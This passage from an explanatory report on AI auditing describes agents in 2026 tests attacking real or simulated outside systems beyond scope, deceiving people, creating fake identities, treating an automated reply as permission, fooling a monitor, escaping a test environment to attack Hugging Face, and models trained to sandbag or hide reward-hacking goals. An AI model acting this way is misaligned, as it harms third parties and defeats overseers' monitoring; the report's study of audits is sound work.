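Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is common in capability tests. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The open connection explains how the agents reached real targets, but not why they deceived people, which nobody had told them to do.

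The instructions may have contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to finish the task. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but AISI says it didn't specifically forbid using the open internet or deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

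These were not isolated cases. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test that July, and a second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The main lessons concern containment:

- Evaluators should allow internet access only when they can justify it, and limit it to what the task needs. Telling an agent that it is offline doesn't disconnect it.
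- Monitoring should be able to stop a run while it is happening. AISI noticed the problem through its general security monitoring, which wasn't watching the test itself.
- Monitors shouldn't rely on the agent's explanations. One type that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated.
- Evaluators should check that the agent can solve the task by permitted means, and state what is out of bounds. They should still build the environment on the assumption that the agent may ignore those limits.
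- Developers should set security requirements for outside partners that test models without safeguards, as Anthropic now does.

Stricter containment may make a test understate what an agent can do, because real attackers have internet access and an agent without it may do worse. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is another reason to treat that result as a minimum.

### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

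In September 2026 AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly, this time in a simulation that could not affect real systems. It tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one against out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

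If both percentages come from the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits is 48, with counts of 14 and 3. In a test of that size, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate in the same simulation could be from about 18 to 43 per cent.

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that normally try to block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A company that lets agents work overnight could easily have a similar automatic reply. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the agent still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the behaviour.

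OpenAI had ranked the models in the opposite order. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a separate simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. However, GPT-6 Astra searched for login details more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

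These results could all be correct. GPT-6 Astra may behave better in most coding work but worse in a hacking exercise where it finds a way to win by attacking outsiders. OpenAI's result of zero applies to the situation OpenAI tested, and AISI's results show that it doesn't hold in every similar situation.

The 29.2 per cent figure does not predict how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. Few users give it hacking challenges, the public version has safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation. That possibility still matters to a developer deciding how much freedom to give the agent, because the attack would not require a malicious user.

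Anthropic had similar difficulty interpreting its attempts to recreate the July incidents. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time, and only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how concerning the lower rate is.

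Tests modelled on past incidents are also poor at finding new kinds of failure. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave so severely, because none combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Anthropic added such a test after the attacks.

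## Inspecting a model's internals and training data

Most of the tests described so far judge a model by what it writes or does, which can mislead if the model recognises the test or underperforms on purpose. Auditors can also examine the model's internals, alter its weights to see what changes, or search its training data. Developers rarely let outsiders do any of this with their most advanced models, and experiments have given mixed results on how much it would help.

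### The argument against relying on black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. They give six main reasons:

1. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, for example, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
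2. They can't test the parts of a system separately, such as the model without its filter.
3. Outputs can give a false picture of how a model reaches its decisions. A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination but still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match its actual reasoning.
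4. A bad output reveals little about how to repair the model. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but researchers have almost entirely undone such safety training by fine-tuning models on a few harmful examples.
5. Access to the internals makes stronger tests possible. Auditors can use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.
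6. Some problems are visible only in the developer's records. Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. If the records show that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers, for instance, auditors know which biases to look for.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that auditors should get more access when an audit needs more scrutiny. They don't claim that deep access is enough to make an audit good.

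The fifth reason is well supported. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. But this shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a closed model without seeing inside it, as long as a similar open model exists.

White-box methods might also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is very hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably can't tailor its answers in this way. This is better evidence than a hundred neutral answers, but it isn't proof, because the model may store the information in a form the classifier can't detect.

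An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, and more. Experiments are needed to show how much more they would find in a real audit, where time is limited and tools are imperfect.

### Security objections and possible remedies

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or even the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several risks. The probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator could leak a method for getting past a filter, misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Supervising outsiders also takes up staff time.

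The two papers propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The developer can run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return only the results, so that auditors never hold a copy of the model. They could first develop their tests on a mock model and dataset. But some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.
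- **Physical.** Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors similarly visit nuclear facilities in person.
- **Legal.** Contracts can impose confidentiality and limit auditors to the information they need. US law already has rules on conflicts of interest for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about that of common existing practices. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Their argument is plausible but largely untested for the deepest access. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

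Even with better security, a developer might refuse access because auditors could find faults that damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that developers and evaluators can say more precisely what an evaluation involved. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
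|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, direct access to filters |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | No more than Level 1 | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected them |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
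| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or low-risk model | A large rise in ability | A very large rise in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, so two reports could label the same access differently.

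The access developers give doesn't match a single level either. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in the UK and US several versions of their safety classifiers and details such as the classifiers' scores, which is more than Level 1 requires. But outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, far less than the 20 working days that even Level 1 requires, a figure Charnock and colleagues took from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

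They think leading developers can clearly reach Level 2 now. Their account of current practice is based on public information, so some evaluators may have more access than it describes.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can compare how well auditors do with different tools and levels of access.

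The model in Anthropic's 2025 game had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and had further training to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed could only query the model through an API, while a successful team had the model's weights and training data. One of the researchers' techniques was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it hides when answering as an assistant.

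This result supports deeper access, but it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. Only one team was limited to queries, so the difference could also have been due to skill or luck.

AI agents can play the same game many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

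Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models to compare tools on a wider range of behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, and combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

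The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse.

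The transcripts suggest why. One white-box tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Another model had a hidden tendency to write code that only appeared to solve impossible problems. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts found signs of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the tendency.

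These results cast doubt on the idea that more access automatically produces better audits, but they are a weak reason to refuse auditors that access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more skilled investigator might make better use of the same tools. The best black-box tools also need more control over the model's input format than a public chat product may offer.

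### Games in which the model underperforms

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. One team trained five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others performed normally but could have suspicious-looking habits, such as overusing double negatives.

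A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining activations. The team then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models. It misclassified most of the models both times, partly because the odd habits caused false alarms.

Training was the most useful method. A single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score after brief training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Developers can still use this method if they only want an accurate score and don't need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

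With one team of auditors and so few models, the game can't give a reliable detection rate. The researchers also directly trained models to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be easier to catch, for example if it wrote down its plan, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

Auditors have done better with models that don't hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents were much more successful at finding planted racial, gender and age biases when the model expressed its bias more often (a correlation of 0.79).

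In all these games, researchers had planted the behaviours, usually with a short, narrow round of training. Such training can leave clear traces inside a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

### Access, queries and computing power

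Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to perform the audit from the information it receives. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, then the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access level, number of queries and probe size 64 times.

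| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access, mostly to one hidden layer |

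A fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A lending model that averages 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for another has a gap of 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is having too few of them.

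In the second task, the auditor asked for the model's answer to one input, and a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose substitute answers that reversed the model's decision with similar confidence. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

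With only the model's decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average therefore reached only about 0.69, and many manipulated answers remained hard to detect even with full access to the activations. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

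For the third task, the researchers used existing conversations with four open-weight language models of 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In some conversations, the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data didn't fully replace this access. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

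The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, such as pretending not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the original kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. An AUROC of 0.67 means that an honest reply would look more suspicious than a new kind of lie in about a third of comparisons. More training data often made performance on new kinds worse. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to deceive rather than lying in general. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would badly mislead readers about how well the detector might work on a real model.

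### Why these results may not apply to frontier models

The first two tasks used classifiers with five inputs and three small hidden layers, trained on synthetic data. A frontier model is much larger, and its answers can be pages long. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand similar classifiers for which they knew the right answers. Someone auditing a new frontier model has no such collection, and often doesn't know what fault to look for.

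A simple probe also gives only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might get more from the same access. "Computing power" in the study means only the number of parameters in the probe, so the results don't predict what an auditor could gain by running AI agents for a week. The study's charts of how resources trade off use the run that scored best on the test data out of 64, which a real auditor couldn't identify.

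The lie-detection task is closer to real audits because it used large language models, but the lies were staged and the models were smaller than today's leading ones. The study is not a sound basis for deciding how many extra queries a developer could offer in place of activations, but it does give good reason to match auditors' access to the question they are investigating. Auditors who want to compare outcomes between groups may need little more than a large number of queries, while those who suspect the developer of altering the answers need to see more of the model.

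### How a training-data audit works

None of these experiments measured the value of training data separately. Data audits can answer some questions that neither outputs nor activations can settle, such as whether a developer trained its image generator on illegal images. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. They check the files against the training records, to make sure that they have the dataset that the developer actually used.
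2. They run every file through the same kind of fingerprint matching and classifier that OpenAI uses on uploads.
3. People with legal permission to view the material confirm the matches.
4. The auditor traces each confirmed image to its source, finds out why the developer's filters missed it, and identifies which models trained on it.

A random sample is a poor substitute for searching the full dataset. If 1,000 of a billion images were illegal, a random sample of a million would contain one of them on average, and would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

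A confirmed match proves that the image was in the dataset, but not that the model can generate abuse images. Output tests can't prove whether the dataset contained such images, because a model may never reproduce an image it trained on, and a model trained on clean data may still produce abuse images. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the dataset is clean, because the fingerprints cover only known images and the classifier can miss others.

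A 2023 audit by Thiel found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of images and captions. Casper and colleagues cite it and earlier work by Birhane and colleagues as examples of audits that found hateful, sexual or abusive content others had overlooked in widely used datasets. Outsiders could do these audits because the datasets were public.

Auditors can also check whether the training data contained benchmark questions, which would settle many arguments about contamination. They can look for copyrighted works and for poisoned data, which is material that someone planted to corrupt the model.

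Leading developers allow very little inspection of their training data. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than Level 1 requires, so their Level 2 adds no further requirement. An evaluator at Level 1 might learn that the developer excluded certain websites or included some material on biology, but couldn't check either claim against the data.

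Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled querying as one way for developers to disclose more. The auditor could search the training dataset for a benchmark question or an image's fingerprint without receiving a copy of the data. This would protect most of the developer's secrets, but the auditor would still need evidence that the search covered the whole dataset.

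## Auditing the developer

Even full access to a model's weights and training data reveals little about how the company that built it behaves, so auditors also have to examine the developer. Few outsiders have done this for leading AI companies, and the companies have set most of the terms.

### What tests of a finished model miss

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone testing the public product during those eleven months would have missed this gap, because the classifiers worked there and outside testers don't have access to the part of the company where they were off.

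Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, which gives its own estimate of the dangers its models pose. The report also revealed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, so a pre-release test would never cover it.

Training can also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. METR therefore proposes that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training is suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.

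A test also can't show whether the developer delayed a launch after a bad score or simply reran the test until the score improved.

### The steps of an organisational audit

There is no settled procedure for auditing an AI company, but Brundage and colleagues propose principles for one. In an invented case that shows how these would work, a developer claims that its biological-weapons filter checks every request to its most capable model, including requests from staff and contractors.

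The auditors first set the scope. Brundage and colleagues want the industry's audits as a whole to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit can cover fewer. This one covers misuse, but it must include the company's internal tools as well as the product it sells. The scope matters because a company's own documents can leave out a serious risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, calls it odd that Anthropic's August report excludes cyberattacks from its core threats. Auditors who checked only the claims in that report would leave out cyberattacks too.

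Next, the auditors make the claim precise enough to test. If the claim is that a filter runs on "every request", it needs a start date, a list of model versions and a definition of a request. The auditors also choose the standards they will apply, such as the company's safety policy, the law and good practice elsewhere in the industry. A filter could run on every request, as claimed, and still fail a standard because it misses too many dangerous ones.

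The auditors then ask for documents, including diagrams of how requests reach the model, the history of changes to the filter, and any approved exceptions. Interviews help them interpret the documents. An engineer may mention a tool that somebody built in a hurry and never added to the diagram. Staff are more likely to say such things without a manager in the room, so METR's request that developers allow private interviews is a good sign. People misremember, so the auditors should check what they hear against the records.

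How the auditors sample those records can decide whether they find the fault. If the forgotten tool carries 0.1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 150 requests has an 86 per cent chance of containing none from it (0.999¹⁵⁰). The auditors are much more likely to find the fault if they list every route to the model and sample each one separately. They also have to make sure the log is complete. If the filter itself writes the log, the log will contain only requests that the filter checked, and no sample from it could reveal the fault. Comparing the log with the company's records of computing use could expose the missing requests.

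The auditors also test each route themselves by sending harmless requests that should trigger the filter and checking whether it blocks them. Some details may be too sensitive for the whole audit team to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing these to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly.

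The company reads a draft before publication. It can correct factual errors, for example by showing that the tool closed in March, not May, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusion. The auditors could then conclude that the filter ran on five of the six routes, so the claim was false. They would explain their reasoning, state how much confidence the work supports and recommend repairs. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public might get a redacted version.

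Finally, the report has to state when its conclusion stops being valid. In this case, the conclusion might lapse when the company adds a seventh route or replaces the filter. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once an important assumption fails, so that a company can't keep advertising an audit of a system it has since changed.

Companies can follow much the same steps with their own staff. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out an influential procedure called SMACTR, named after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors examine the product's purpose and the principles it should meet, map the people involved in building it or affected by it, and collect documents on the model and its data. They then test the product, compare the results with the principles,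 and produce a report and a plan to reduce the risks.

SMACTR takes place while the company is still developing the product, when the auditors can change the design or argue against a launch. As employees, they also have access to information that outsiders would have to negotiate for. But they depend on the company for their salaries and careers, and outsiders usually can't tell whether managers followed their advice.

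### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company's claims. Two auditors can both report that a claim is true even if one read only the company's summary and the other spent months examining its records.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
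| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks in greater depth | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
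| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nothing that could hide such deception | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the lower levels can catch honest mistakes and some deception, but a company determined to mislead could withhold a document or supply a different checkpoint from the one it uses. To rule this out, an auditor would need evidence the company can't fake, for instance that the computing records cover every training run and that the tested model is the one staff use.

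Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons. They call for research into making companies easier to audit, and for early pilots by the developers closest to the frontier. Waiting for the results would be a mistake, because a cooperative AAL-2 audit could find the real gap at Anthropic and most of the faults in the invented example.

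### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR has done more of this work in public than most organisations. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. A review is narrower than a full audit because Anthropic writes the argument and METR judges whether it is sound.

The first review covered Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Besides test results, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. The review therefore falls well below AAL-4, but it gave outsiders an informed second opinion on evidence they couldn't see.

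In early 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic shared an unredacted version and other materials. METR assessed the 11 February version and then a revision it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. This is a good way to handle company corrections because readers can see what changed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but thought more analysis would improve it in places.

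In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about a different danger, the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating AI research. Among other things, METR assessed whether Anthropic's report gave adequate information. The argument relied heavily on evidence that the public could read only in summary, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

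In its latest review, in November, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Establishing this required access to information beyond the public report.

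### METR's own risk assessments

A review starts from the developer's argument, so METR has also run two exercises in which it chose more of the questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. The pilot assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or control.

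METR tested internal models, with access to their chains of thought, and reviewed non-public evidence from the companies. It asked what harm agents had the means to do, what motives they might have, and whether the companies' defences left them an opportunity. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR wrote a private report for each company, and how the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to publish. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

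80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) concludes that outsiders have to test unreleased models. A separate METR exercise in spring 2026 supports examining defences too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities.

The second exercise, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined only Anthropic but in more depth. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much AI was contributing. It received data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

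METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that an index combining benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

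METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. If the contributions simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

This finding depended on internal access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October.

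Internal evidence isn't always better, though. Users of the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff gave little thought to their answers, and because individual speedups don't translate directly into company-wide ones.

METR also noted weaknesses in its main estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the acceleration, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes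 it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

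The second reason is serious if faster progress is itself the danger. Even so, the public has to accept the conclusion largely on METR's word. The spring exercise covered four companies with almost no important redactions, so it is sometimes possible to combine deep access with an open account of the evidence. The two conflict most when the evidence is about how a company trains its models.

### The Hugging Face incident

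From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. This delay was a failure of the company's monitoring, which a pre-release test of the model could not have revealed.

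Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

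The scale of the coordination is more certain than the explanation of the agents' motives, because it comes from records of what the agents did. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they couldn't put it back in the same situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did when it studied its own models' attacks. They also had very little time. To read everything on the board in six days, each person would have had to read about 3,900 items a day.

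An agreed list of questions keeps a short investigation focused, but it limits what the investigators can follow up. Seven questions about one attack can't establish whether similar attacks were common. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. An auditor with access to OpenAI's full incident log could count the cases and check how the company handled a sample of them.

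### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The hardest negotiations were over publication. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

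Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. This arrangement is separate from the exercise on the pace of progress, which began earlier. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, but it says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it.

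Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. In return, METR keeps the evaluators separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

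These terms are much better than those the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had, but the limits could still matter a great deal. Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, and METR needed such evidence to study the pace of progress. Withholding even a few categories of information can therefore hide much of the argument, although readers would at least learn if METR objected.

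METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. While SecureBio remains in that tier, a favourable review from it deserves less weight than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

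### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, giving each a specific task. CNA reports that OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement that summer with METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers found weaknesses in its internal monitoring that OpenAI says it has fixed. The blog thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

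| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
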